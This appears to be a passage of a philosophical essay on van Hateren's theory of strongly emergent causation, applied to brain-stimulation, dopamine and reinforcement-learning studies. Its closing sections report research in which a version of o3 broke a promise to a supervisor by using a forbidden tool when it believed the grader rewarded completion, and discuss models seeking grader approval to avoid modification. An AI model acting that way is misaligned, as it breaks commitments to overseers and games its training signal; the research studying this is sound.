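Van Hateren accepts that C depends on physical processes but denies that they fully account for its power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* distinguishes two kinds of emergence that bear on this claim. Weakly emergent phenomena are real and can have their own laws, but they have no fundamentally new powers, so they are consistent with closure. Strongly emergent phenomena have powers that their physical bases lack.

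*Between Armaments and Ornaments* (Onnis, 2024) discusses the philosopher Mark Bedau's more exact definition of weak emergence. A large-scale state is weakly emergent if it can be derived from the small-scale rules and external conditions, but only by simulation. In John Conway's Game of Life, for example, each cell in a grid updates its state according to the states of its eight neighbours. These simple rules produce elaborate patterns, and often there is no quicker way to find out what will appear than to run the game. By this standard, the average fitness of the two-form system is not even weakly emergent, since it can be calculated with a line of algebra. Van Hateren's full model, with competing populations and a changing environment, probably does need simulation.

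Onnis argues that such patterns can become strongly emergent in living things. The skin scales of the ocellated lizard change colour according to rules like those of a cellular grid, and Onnis suggests that the resulting pattern has a new power because it conveys information to other animals. This argument does not rely on randomness. It raises the same question as the match between x and f, which is whether there is anything more to the power than the pattern and the animals that see it together.

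Rodríguez Higuera suggested that the theory needs only weak emergence. Van Hateren (2017) replied in *A Clear and Understood Case of Strong Emergence* that X gives an organism causal powers that are not equivalent to the combined powers of its parts. If "combined" means only added up, the lawnmower has such powers too. If it also covers how the parts are organised and interact, the claim needs a further argument, which van Hateren supplied in 2021.

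*What is emergence, after all?* (2025) argues that strong emergence goes beyond scientific method because it introduces causal principles with no basis in the dynamics of the underlying parts. This objection does not apply to van Hateren's mechanism, which uses only ordinary components and could in principle be built. But that also makes it less clear why the emergence should be called strong.

A criticism of Hoel's theory of causal emergence seems more relevant. According to *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023), Dewhurst argued that Hoel's large-scale causes are causal explanations based on information theory, rather than "genuinely novel causal powers". Hoel uses interventions to identify those causes, and van Hateren uses them to show that C is a cause. Even if intervening on a variable changes an outcome, that doesn't by itself show that the variable has a power its physical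 basis lacks.

### The argument from randomness

Van Hateren's further argument tries to show that no physical basis fixes what C does:

1. The process X is not enough to fix C, because C also depends on f.
2. A wider basis would have to include the whole organism and everything in its surroundings that affects its fitness.
3. C raises later fitness through a long series of random changes. Nothing settles any of them until it happens, and each one alters the chances of the next.
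4. If someone rebuilt the wider basis from scratch and let it run, different changes would occur, and C and its effect would turn out differently.
5. So even the wider basis does not fix the causal power of C.

Recording the changes and making the copy repeat them would not help. Van Hateren regards this as cheating, because the repeated changes would no longer be random.

Van Hateren concedes that C would be only weakly emergent if the system were deterministic, and that the same is true of most systems that combine deterministic processes with randomness. In van Hateren's view, this system is special because x controls the size of the random changes, the changes alter the organism, and the altered organism produces a new x. The noise in this cycle does not average out. Van Hateren earlier called the result "active causation" and placed it midway between deterministic and random causation.

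However, a system can have such a cycle without any new power. Pólya's urn, a standard example in probability theory, starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another ball of the same colour, and repeats this many times. If the first ball is red, the chance of red on the next draw is 2/3, and after two reds it is 3/4. Each random draw changes the contents by a fixed rule, and the contents set the chances for the next draw. The noise does not average out. After thousands of draws the urn may be 90 per cent red or 20 per cent red, and a second run from the same start will usually settle on a different mixture. Nobody can divide the final mixture into a caused part and an uncaused part. But the balls, the rule and the chances explain everything the urn does, and the difference between runs shows only that the process is random.

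Van Hateren could reply that the urn favours neither colour, whereas the organism's changes favour higher fitness, and natural selection preserves the process responsible. That difference is real, but the organism stays longer in fitter forms because x controls R, and van Hateren describes that control as conventional material causation.

Another objection is that the mechanism works just as well without real randomness. Computer simulations usually take their "random" numbers from a deterministic rule, which produces the same list whenever it starts from the same number. The simulations in which organisms with adjustable variability won all 100 contests probably did this too. A two-form system that runs on such numbers will still average about 1.83, and less if x is less accurate. By van Hateren's own classification, C is only weakly emergent in such a system. An accurate estimate therefore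 raises fitness just as much without strong emergence, and it is hard to see what a strongly emergent power would add.

Van Hateren says that randomness is indispensable because C would have no effect without it. The mechanism does need varied changes that are not aimed at higher fitness, but those changes don't have to be undetermined. Van Hateren could answer that strong emergence concerns what exists rather than what anyone can observe, so two systems that behave alike may still differ in whether they have it. But that difference would be in whether the random changes had sufficient causes, and the match between x and f would be the same in both systems.

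It is also uncertain how much of the randomness in organisms is the kind the argument needs. Van Hateren cites a calculation by Berry about a single electron at the edge of the visible universe. If we don't know where the electron is, we are too uncertain about its gravity to predict how molecules here will move beyond a tiny fraction of a second. But the electron's gravity is a physical cause, and in classical physics it would help to determine how the molecules move. Van Hateren regards such disturbances as at least indistinguishable from true randomness, and limits the case against closure to systems smaller than the whole universe. But closure covers all physical causes, however distant, so only events that nothing anywhere determines, as some quantum events may be, could help to refute it.

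### Closure when events are a matter of chance

Van Hateren takes the closure thesis from Papineau, who holds that every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause to the extent that it has a sufficient cause at all. The final clause exempts random events. Van Hateren argues that this exemption does not cover later fitness, because later fitness has a "mixed origin". It is partly caused and partly uncaused, and the cycle mixes the two so thoroughly that they cannot be separated, even in principle. The question of to what extent later fitness has a sufficient physical cause therefore has no answer. Van Hateren concludes that the mechanism is a counterexample to closure.

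But a case does not refute the thesis if the thesis does not apply to it. A counterexample would have to be a physical effect with a sufficient cause but no sufficient physical cause. The fitness that an organism reaches on a particular occasion is not such an effect, because it has no sufficient cause of any kind. Even given C and all the physical facts, the organism could still end up at form B through a run of bad luck.

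This defence of closure is not entirely satisfying, because the thesis would also allow a non-physical cause to change the odds of a random event. Physicalists who think some events are random therefore need a thesis about chances as well, roughly that physical conditions fix the chance of every physical event, in so far as anything does.

The two-form system makes it possible to check whether C violates this thesis. Let p now be the chance that the system is at form A at time t. Then

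dp/dt = 0.5(1 − p) − 0.1p,

and if the system is equally likely to start at either form,

p = 5/6 − (1/3)e^(−0.6t).

Expected fitness is 1 + p, which is 1.65 after one unit of time and 1.82 after five, as before. Nobody can predict when the system will next change form, but the two rates fix the chance of finding it at A at any time, and x sets those rates physically. C would violate the closure of chances only if the true chances differed from those the rates give, and nothing in the model makes them differ.

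The feedback does not change this conclusion, because the chance of a history is the product of the chances of its steps, each depending on the earlier steps. In Pólya's urn, the chance of drawing red, then red, then blue is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4, or 1/12. Van Hateren multiplied chances in the same way to look for the influence of x on the history of a lineage. That calculation assumes that each hereditary change has a definite chance, given the organism's estimate of its fitness.

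Van Hateren also argues that mainstream physicalism leaves out a law, namely that C affects later fitness. Van Hateren agrees that the features of a whole depend on its parts and how they are combined, but denies that the laws governing the parts' interactions are enough to explain what X does.

In the two-form system, the equation relating accuracy to average fitness, 7/6 + 2a/3, followed from the rates of change and the fitnesses of the two forms, so that law is not an additional one. This seems to be the best reason to doubt that C's power is strongly emergent. No one could do this derivation for a real organism, but if the relationship were merely too complicated to derive by hand, it would be weakly emergent.

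### A cause without a location

Van Hateren has another reason for thinking that C is not a material cause. X is a process in the organism, and F is a process in the organism and its surroundings, but the match between x and f is a relation between two values and has no location. If material causes are events or processes with a location, C is not one of them. Van Hateren concludes that C is non-material, though perhaps still physical in a very broad sense.

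Philosophers disagree about what kind of thing a cause can be. Some say that causes are events, which happen at particular places and times. Others allow facts to be causes, and the intervention test applies to variables. If only located events can be causes, then C is not a cause, and the real causes are events in X and F. If facts and variables can be causes too, then C can be one, but its lack of a location does not make it non-material. For example, the distance between the Earth and the Moon affects the tides. That distance is not an event and doesn't happen anywhere, but it is a fact about two material things. Van Hateren seems to use the strict view of causes to show that C is not material, and the more permissive view to show that it is a cause.

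Van Hateren anticipates the objection that this confuses a measure with a cause, and replies that C is at first only a measure of how well x fits f, and has no effects. On this account, the mechanism that connects x to random change then gives C a causal power, and anything that can influence other things must exist as an entity. C's two roles do not interfere with each other because they operate at different speeds, with x producing its estimates quickly and fitness rising slowly.

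The difference in speed explains how x can remain accurate while fitness is rising, but it does not show that a new entity has appeared. Suppose the pipe between the two water tanks has a valve. While the valve is closed, the difference between the water levels causes no flow. When someone opens it, the difference starts to drive water through the pipe, but the only new thing is a connection between the tanks. In van Hateren's mechanism, x's control of R seems to play the same part as that connection.

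### The Dual-Laws Model

Ohmura and Kuniyoshi, in *Avoiding Epiphenomenalism in Theories of Consciousness*, try to make room for higher-level causes while keeping physical determinism. Their subject is consciousness rather than fitness. They argue that physical laws describe how one state follows another but do not identify which variables are causes. Newton's second law, for instance, relates force, mass and acceleration, but we need further knowledge to say that changing the force changes the acceleration and not the reverse. A causal description adds this direction. They conclude that causal closure does not follow from physics alone, but also requires the assumption that causation is nothing more than physical determination.

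In their *Dual-Laws Model*, a higher level acts on the parts that compose it:

1. Groups of neurons form networks, and each network works as a mathematical function that turns inputs into outputs.
2. A separate circuit selects several of these networks and puts them in order. The selection defines an equation that they have to satisfy.
3. A feedback mechanism measures how far the networks are from satisfying the equation, and adjusts their neurons and synapses to reduce the error.
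4. The separate circuit changes the selection from time to time, according to its own slower dynamics.

Suppose one network doubles a number and another adds 3, and the equation requires them to give the same result in either order. Starting from 5, doubling first gives 13 and adding first gives 16, so the error is 3. The feedback mechanism then adjusts the networks until the error disappears, perhaps by making the second network add 0. If the circuit selected a different equation, the same networks would change differently.

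Ohmura and Kuniyoshi call this whole-to-parts causation, because changing how the networks are combined changes the neurons that compose them. They locate the cause in the selection, which does not depend on the current state of those neurons. But the selection is itself a state of a physical circuit, so one could also describe the process as one part of the brain controlling another. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi accept that, in purely physical terms, the model is a single system in which each state determines the next.

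They don't claim to refute Kim's argument, which they take to be about a single higher-level state and its own physical basis. That leaves open what the selection does beyond what the neurons in the selecting circuit do. They answer that physical and causal descriptions represent the same system in different ways and don't compete. This answer resembles the autonomy replies to the exclusion argument.

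Unlike van Hateren's mechanism, the model doesn't depend on randomness. It is also easier to see how the model's error can be a cause, since a mechanism inside the system measures the error and uses it to adjust the synapses. But this error is a mismatch between some networks and an equation that the system itself has selected. C is a match between an estimate and the organism's actual fitness, and nothing in van Hateren's organism measures it. To measure C, the organism would have to compare x with f, but it can access f only through estimates such as x.

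## What this means for goals acquired by learning

Nobody has found van Hateren's X process, but since the 1950s experimenters have altered signals in animals' brains that seem to register how well things are going. Programmers can alter similar signals in the networks they train. What such an experiment shows depends on whether it changed the vehicle, the target or the match between them. Most change the vehicle and leave the target alone, which also disrupts the match.

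### A signal of success without the success

Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, reported that rats would keep pressing a lever when the only reward was a brief electric current in their brains. According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, for three hours each press sent current through an implanted electrode, and for another 30 minutes the lever did nothing. Olds and Milner recorded the share of 30-second intervals in which the rat pressed at least once. With the electrode in the septal area, just above the hypothalamus, the current controlled the rats' behaviour perhaps more strongly than any reward previously used in experiments. At some other sites rats did all they could to avoid the current, and at many it made no difference.

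*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) gives hourly rates for a similar box with a pedal. When the pedal did nothing, a rat stepped on it about 25 times in the first hour, because the pedal stood in front of the only opening, and about five times an hour or less after that. When the pedal delivered a rewarding current, the rat pressed it at least 200 times in the first hour, and the rate reached 7,000 an hour at the most effective brain sites. One rat pressed the pedal more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again. In another test, rats had to cross an electrified grid to reach the next lever. Well-fed rats tolerated far more painful foot shocks to get the brain current than rats that hadn't eaten for 24 hours tolerated to get food.

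The current changed the vehicle, the physical signal, without giving the rats food, water or mates. The signal no longer matched the things that normally produce it, but the rats kept pressing the lever. Their behavior depended on the signal itself, which is also why the two voles with the same gauge reading behaved alike.

The current also gave the rats a goal that they pursued later. Olds had hungry rats run a maze with a pedal at the end. Their first run of the day took over 100 seconds on average on the first day, and about 50, 30 and 12 seconds on the next three days. Before each of those later runs, they had received no current since the day before, so they went to the pedal because of what they had learned. A false signal had therefore acted as a structuring cause, in Dretske's sense, of a new goal.

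It is harder to say what the signal stands for. Olds thought that the current excited cells that normally mediate the effects of rewards such as food and sex. But the firing might mean that the rat is doing well, that something was better than expected, or that the rat should do the same thing again, and the pressing fits all three. It also fits van Hateren's theory, which predicts that an animal with an artificially high x will change its behavior very little. Ordinary reinforcement would have the same effect, though, so these rats are not evidence for X.

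### Faking a prediction error

*The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine* recounts later studies which found that blocking the chemical messenger dopamine disrupts self-stimulation. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* reports that in recordings from macaques in the 1990s, 55 to 80 per cent of dopamine neurons fired more when a reward was unexpected, did not change when it was fully expected, and fired less when an expected reward failed to arrive. This pattern matches a *reward prediction error*, the reward received minus the reward expected. But the recordings could not show that the firing caused any learning, since it could have been only a correlate, like the barometer reading.

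Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013), in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, tested this by optogenetics, a technique that makes chosen neurons fire in response to light. Their main experiment used an effect called *blocking*:

1. Over 14 or 15 sessions, rats learned that a sound meant sucrose at a port.
2. For four days, a flashing lamp came on together with the sound, and the same sucrose followed. The sound already predicted the sucrose, so there was no error, and rats normally learn little about the lamp.
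3. In one group, a laser made dopamine neurons fire as the sucrose arrived, using twenty pulses in one second.
4. The next day, all the rats saw the lamp alone.

On the first test trial, the rats that had received false errors spent more time at the port during the lamp than rats in either control group. One control group got the laser but lacked the light-sensitive neurons, and the other got the stimulation between trials. Averaged over all three test trials, the difference among the groups fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055).

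A false error should leave the rat expecting more sucrose than it gets. Suppose the sound predicts 1 unit and the rat gets 1, so the true error is 0. If the laser always adds 0.5 to the error signal, the rat's expectation rises to 1.5, where the true error of −0.5 cancels the 0.5 added by the laser.

In another experiment, Steinberg and colleagues stopped giving the sucrose, and the control rats gradually lost interest in the port. Rats whose dopamine neurons were stimulated when the sucrose was due spent more time at the empty port than the controls did, and still did so the next day, without stimulation.

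The target of an error signal is the gap between the reward a rat receives and the reward it expects. The laser changed the signal but not the gap, and the rats learned from the signal. Outside the laboratory, the signal usually matches the gap, which helps explain why rats mostly learn useful things. This match helps determine whether what a rat learns is useful, just as the fit between map and maze helped determine whether it found food.

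Steinberg and colleagues tested whether the stimulation worked by making the sucrose more attractive, which would have produced a real prediction error. They paired the stimulation with one of two equally popular flavours, and the rats afterwards liked both as much as before. The effect does not depend on long stimulation either. The natural burst lasts only about 200 milliseconds, and *Optogenetic Mimicry of the Transient Activation of Dopamine Neurons by Natural Reward* (Kim, Baratta and colleagues, 2012) found that imitating it in mice was enough to reinforce an action.

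Researchers still disagree about what the burst represents. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* reports three optogenetic experiments in which cues acquired no value of their own. Instead, the rats associated each cue with whatever came next, even if it was another cue with no value. If this is right, the burst may mean something closer to "learn what follows what" than "that was better than expected". Both sides agree that making the neurons fire changes what rats learn. To decide between the two interpretations, experimenters had to look at which relations in the world the rats learned about.

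### An estimate that a programmer can delete

*Reinforcement learning* trains a program by giving it a numerical reward when it does well. Many such programs learn from a version of the prediction error that includes rewards still to come:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s).

Here s is the program's situation before a move, s′ is the situation after it, and r is any reward received in between. V is an estimate of the total future reward from a given situation, and γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

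In an *actor–critic* system, one component, the critic, produces V, and another, the actor, chooses the moves. Suppose a program controls a simulated rat at a junction. The room on the left contains food worth 1 on 80 per cent of trials, and the room on the right on 20 per cent. The critic has learned these values, 0.8 and 0.2. If γ is 0.9 and the actor goes each way half the time, the junction itself is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. When the simulated rat turns left,

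δ = 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.45 = 0.27.

The left turn was better than average, so training makes it more likely. Under a standard rule with a learning rate of 1, the chance of turning left rises from 50 to 53 per cent.

Suppose a programmer swaps the critic's values for the two rooms and stops the critic from correcting itself. A left turn then gives an error of −0.27, and the chance of turning left falls to 47 per cent. This fall is a change for the worse, but it would be a change for the better if the programmer also swapped the food. As with the map and the maze, someone can still attribute this difference to the critic and the food jointly rather than to the match between them.

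After training, the programmer can delete the critic and the actor will go on choosing the same moves, because it never used the critic's estimate of success, V, to choose them. V was therefore only a structuring cause, which shaped the actor during training. If the programmer keeps the critic after training, V may still be accurate and a researcher could find it inside the program, but changing it would no longer affect any move. So finding an accurate estimate of success in a trained network isn't enough to show that the estimate affects the network's behavior.

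However, in many systems the actor and the critic share most of their layers, so deleting the critic removes only its final output. Learning to predict reward helped shape the shared layers, and the actor may still use the information about value that they carry.

Even during training, the critic's accuracy can matter less than one might expect. In some systems the actor learns from the reward that it eventually gets, minus the critic's estimate b for the junction. Let p be the chance of turning left, and h the number inside the actor that sets p. Ignoring the discount γ, the average change in h is proportional to

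p(1 − p)(0.8 − b) − (1 − p)p(0.2 − b) = 0.6p(1 − p).

The estimate b cancels out of the average change. A bad estimate makes individual changes more erratic, which can slow learning, but on average they still favour the left. So whether an accurate estimate leads to later success depends on how the system uses it, as van Hateren's idea of complementary causes would suggest.

Some systems use their estimates of future results to choose actions. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of MuZero, which searches through possible futures in a model of its environment and picks the actions with the best predicted results. Altering its predictions can alter its next move. In an actor–critic system that keeps learning while people use it, altering the critic would not affect the next move but could change the system's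 later behavior.

### Rewriting a plan

Bush and colleagues studied a network that has no explicit model of its environment. It plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. Planning ahead helps because a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The network behaves as if it plans, but this could result from learned rules of thumb.

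To look for plans inside the network, the researchers trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity. For each square, one set of probes predicted whether the player would later step onto it, and from which direction. Another set predicted whether the player would push a box off it, and in which direction. The probes were much more accurate when given the network's internal activity than when given the board alone, and their predictions usually formed connected routes. When the researchers made the player stand still for five steps before its first move, the predictions improved, as expected if the network was still forming its plan.

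These results are correlations, so Bush and colleagues went on to edit the activity. They built levels with a short route and a long one, where the network normally takes the short route. They then added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An edit counted as successful only if the network went on to solve the level by the long route. For comparison, they made edits of similar size with patterns from untrained probes. They tried each of the network's three layers, on 200 levels of each type, with these success rates:

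| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's route, untrained probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, untrained probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The board stayed the same, so the edits changed only the vehicles, the internal states that carry the representation. This is good evidence that those states help produce the route the network takes. The critic in an actor–critic system, by contrast, does not help produce behaviour once training is finished.

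A plan relates to its target differently than an estimate does. If someone edits an estimate of the vole's reserves, the reserves stay the same and the estimate becomes wrong. The edited plan represented the network's own future moves, and when the edit worked, the network's moves changed to match the plan, as one would expect of imperative content. Bush and colleagues describe the states as predictions of what the agent will do, but they are also instructions if the agent acts on them.

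The edits don't settle what the plan is about. A copy of the network could control a robot that pushes crates around a warehouse, with the floor encoded like the game's board. The same edit would then send the robot the long way round, but an externalist could say that the plan was now about crates. Researchers call it a plan about boxes because the network's activity varies with the boxes in Sokoban and because the network learned on that game.

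That history is much easier to examine in a network than in a rat. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the network every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. The states that carry the plan developed at about the same time as the network's ability to solve more levels when given extra computing time. Dretske's account would predict this if training kept these states because they helped to solve levels, but the timing alone doesn't prove that training kept them for that reason.

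### Estimates of success in language models

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) looks for something closer to the vole's gauge. It studies language models that run the same layers several times before answering, and uses a probe to read from their internal activity whether the answer will be correct. It then tries to make the models succeed more often by pushing this activity in a direction chosen by one of seven methods. The outputs changed, but none of the methods consistently changed the success rate on new questions. One raised the reward during training but did no better than a random push of the same size on 12 new tasks. The tests were small, but they warn against assuming that the activity a probe uses to predict success also causes it.

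One explanation is that the probe had found something that only correlates with success, such as the question being easy. Changing that representation would not make the model more likely to succeed. But raising a real estimate of success might not help either. If a model used the estimate to decide whether to check its work, raising it would lead to less checking and more mistakes. A more informative test would be whether changing the estimate changes the behaviour that should depend on it, such as how often the model checks an answer or answers "I don't know".

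The timing of an internal state also matters. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) distinguishes features that predict what a model will do later from features that detect what it has already done. A simple probe could estimate the probability of a later behaviour while the model was still reasoning. Researchers who want to change a model's behaviour have usually intervened on the features that detect it. The features that predict it are more like goals, because they are present before the behaviour and so could help to cause it.

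Pushing on an internal state can also have unwanted effects. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) describes a direction in a model's activity that affects whose instructions the model follows when they conflict. Pushing one way favours the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, and pushing the other way favours the user. But pushing too hard distorted the answers. In one case the model said it couldn't take part in a conversation, then carried on with it. One automatic check for the present tense relied mainly on the absence of past-tense verbs, so a distorted text might have passed as obedient. Woodward's conditions rule out this kind of intervention, which affects the outcome by a route other than the internal state.

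### Which target a learned disposition follows

If two things always occur together in training, reward cannot favour a disposition to pursue one over a disposition to pursue the other. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a program rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The program learned to run to the right rather than to look for the coin. The coin explains why running right earned a reward, but nothing in the program has to respond to coins. The bird that avoids monarch butterflies raises a similar problem about content, but here a programmer can move the coin and see whether the program follows it.

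This ambiguity also arises in language models, where it matters more. In training, an automated *grader* scores their answers. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that pursues high scores behaves the same as one that does what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) distinguishes the two by changing a model's beliefs about what the grader rewards and what the developers want.

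Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. The grader and the leadership had to disagree because a model that learns only what the grader likes may infer that users like it too, and then act on that preference for the users' sake.

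They did this with an early and a late version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, both from a single run of reinforcement learning without safety training. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would never use a certain editing tool, which it needed to finish a coding task. It broke the promise at these rates:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
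|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In a broader comparison of four versions across 14 coding tests, the beliefs were about harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. The models again sided more with the grader as training went on, while their choices between other parties changed comparatively little. Højmark and colleagues examined several other explanations, including that later versions were just better at absorbing the documents, and concluded that none of them accounts for the change.

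Højmark and colleagues also tried the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, the users and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. It mostly identified the right party, though the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. They attribute this to weak training of that model.

The documents were false and no grader changed its scoring, so the experiment changed a vehicle, the model's belief about the grader, but not the target. Varying the belief showed that the late version's choices depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded, which testing a single belief could not have shown. But the experiment gives no reason to think that the truth of the belief affected those choices. If the grader had really rewarded completion, a model with the same belief would have broken its promise just as often. The grader's actual scoring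 would affect the model's choices only after the grader next scored the model and training adjusted the model to the result.

Højmark and colleagues cite an experiment by Anthropic, another AI company, that comes closer to testing accuracy because it measured success as well as behaviour. Pushing against the representation of the grader inside the model Claude Fable 5 changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This suggests that the representation had been helping the model to earn reward. To show that it helped because it was accurate, researchers would also have to change the grader and see whether a matching change in the representation restored the reward.

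### Whether a machine needs fitness of its own

*How the Symbol Grounding of Living Organisms Can Be Realized* (van Hateren, 2015) argues that training a machine towards a goal does not make its internal states about anything. Researchers can breed robots for speed by making more copies of the faster designs, but speed is the researchers' criterion. The robots contain no estimate of how well they are doing, and any meaning their states have depends on how people interpret them.

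Suppose that engineers add such an estimate, g, so that a robot changes at random more when it is slow. Van Hateren sees two problems. First, most random changes make things worse. In nature, the rare successes multiply and make up for the many failures, so the fast robots would have to multiply too. If they did this by themselves, what lasted would depend on their fitness, which may have little to do with speed, and g would estimate the wrong thing. Second, g is part of the robot and will change as the robot learns or evolves. Unless engineers can isolate it, g will gradually turn into an estimate of fitness, and van Hateren expects this to happen faster in more intelligent machines.

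Van Hateren advises against the obvious solution of building machines that reproduce. Their goal would be their own reproduction, which is unlikely to agree with human goals, and they would sometimes multiply out of control. Van Hateren leaves open whether some other mechanism could make a machine's states about something. In a later note, van Hateren is stricter about consciousness and says that a machine would first have to be alive.

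The opposing view is that selection by learning is enough to make a state a representation. The accounts of Dretske, Shea and Rupert all give learning a role in this, and what the state of Dretske's rat represented did not depend on the rat's offspring. On such views, the critic's value for the left-hand room is about the reward there, because training adjusted that value whenever it mispredicted the reward.

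The two-form system supports at least part of this view. The calculation of its average fitness did not involve reproduction. If f is instead a score in a game, and x estimates that score, the average score depends on the accuracy of x in exactly the same way. So if accuracy is a cause of later fitness in an organism, it should also be a cause of later scores in a machine. Reproduction helps to answer a separate question, which is how such a mechanism could arise and last without anyone maintaining it.

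Van Hateren could reply that this difference is crucial because people choose the machine's reward and decide which versions to keep, so its goals are really theirs. But van Hateren objected to historical theories because a thing's function has to depend on how it works now, whatever its origin. By that standard, it shouldn't matter whether evolution or an engineer produced the estimate, as long as the quantity it estimates exists now and a better estimate tends to raise that quantity. Van Hateren would need another reason why a representation can target a propensity to survive and reproduce but not a propensity to score well. The claim that high x is good from the organism's own point of view might be such a reason, but it was among the weaker steps in the theory.

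Trained models may also have something a little like fitness, since developers keep some versions, copy them and build on them, and discard others. Højmark and colleagues distinguish a model that seeks the grader's approval as an end in itself from one that seeks it to avoid modification or gain influence later. The second kind of model would need some estimate of its own prospects. Their measurements do not separate the two, so the o3 results do not show whether such an estimate influenced o3's behavior.
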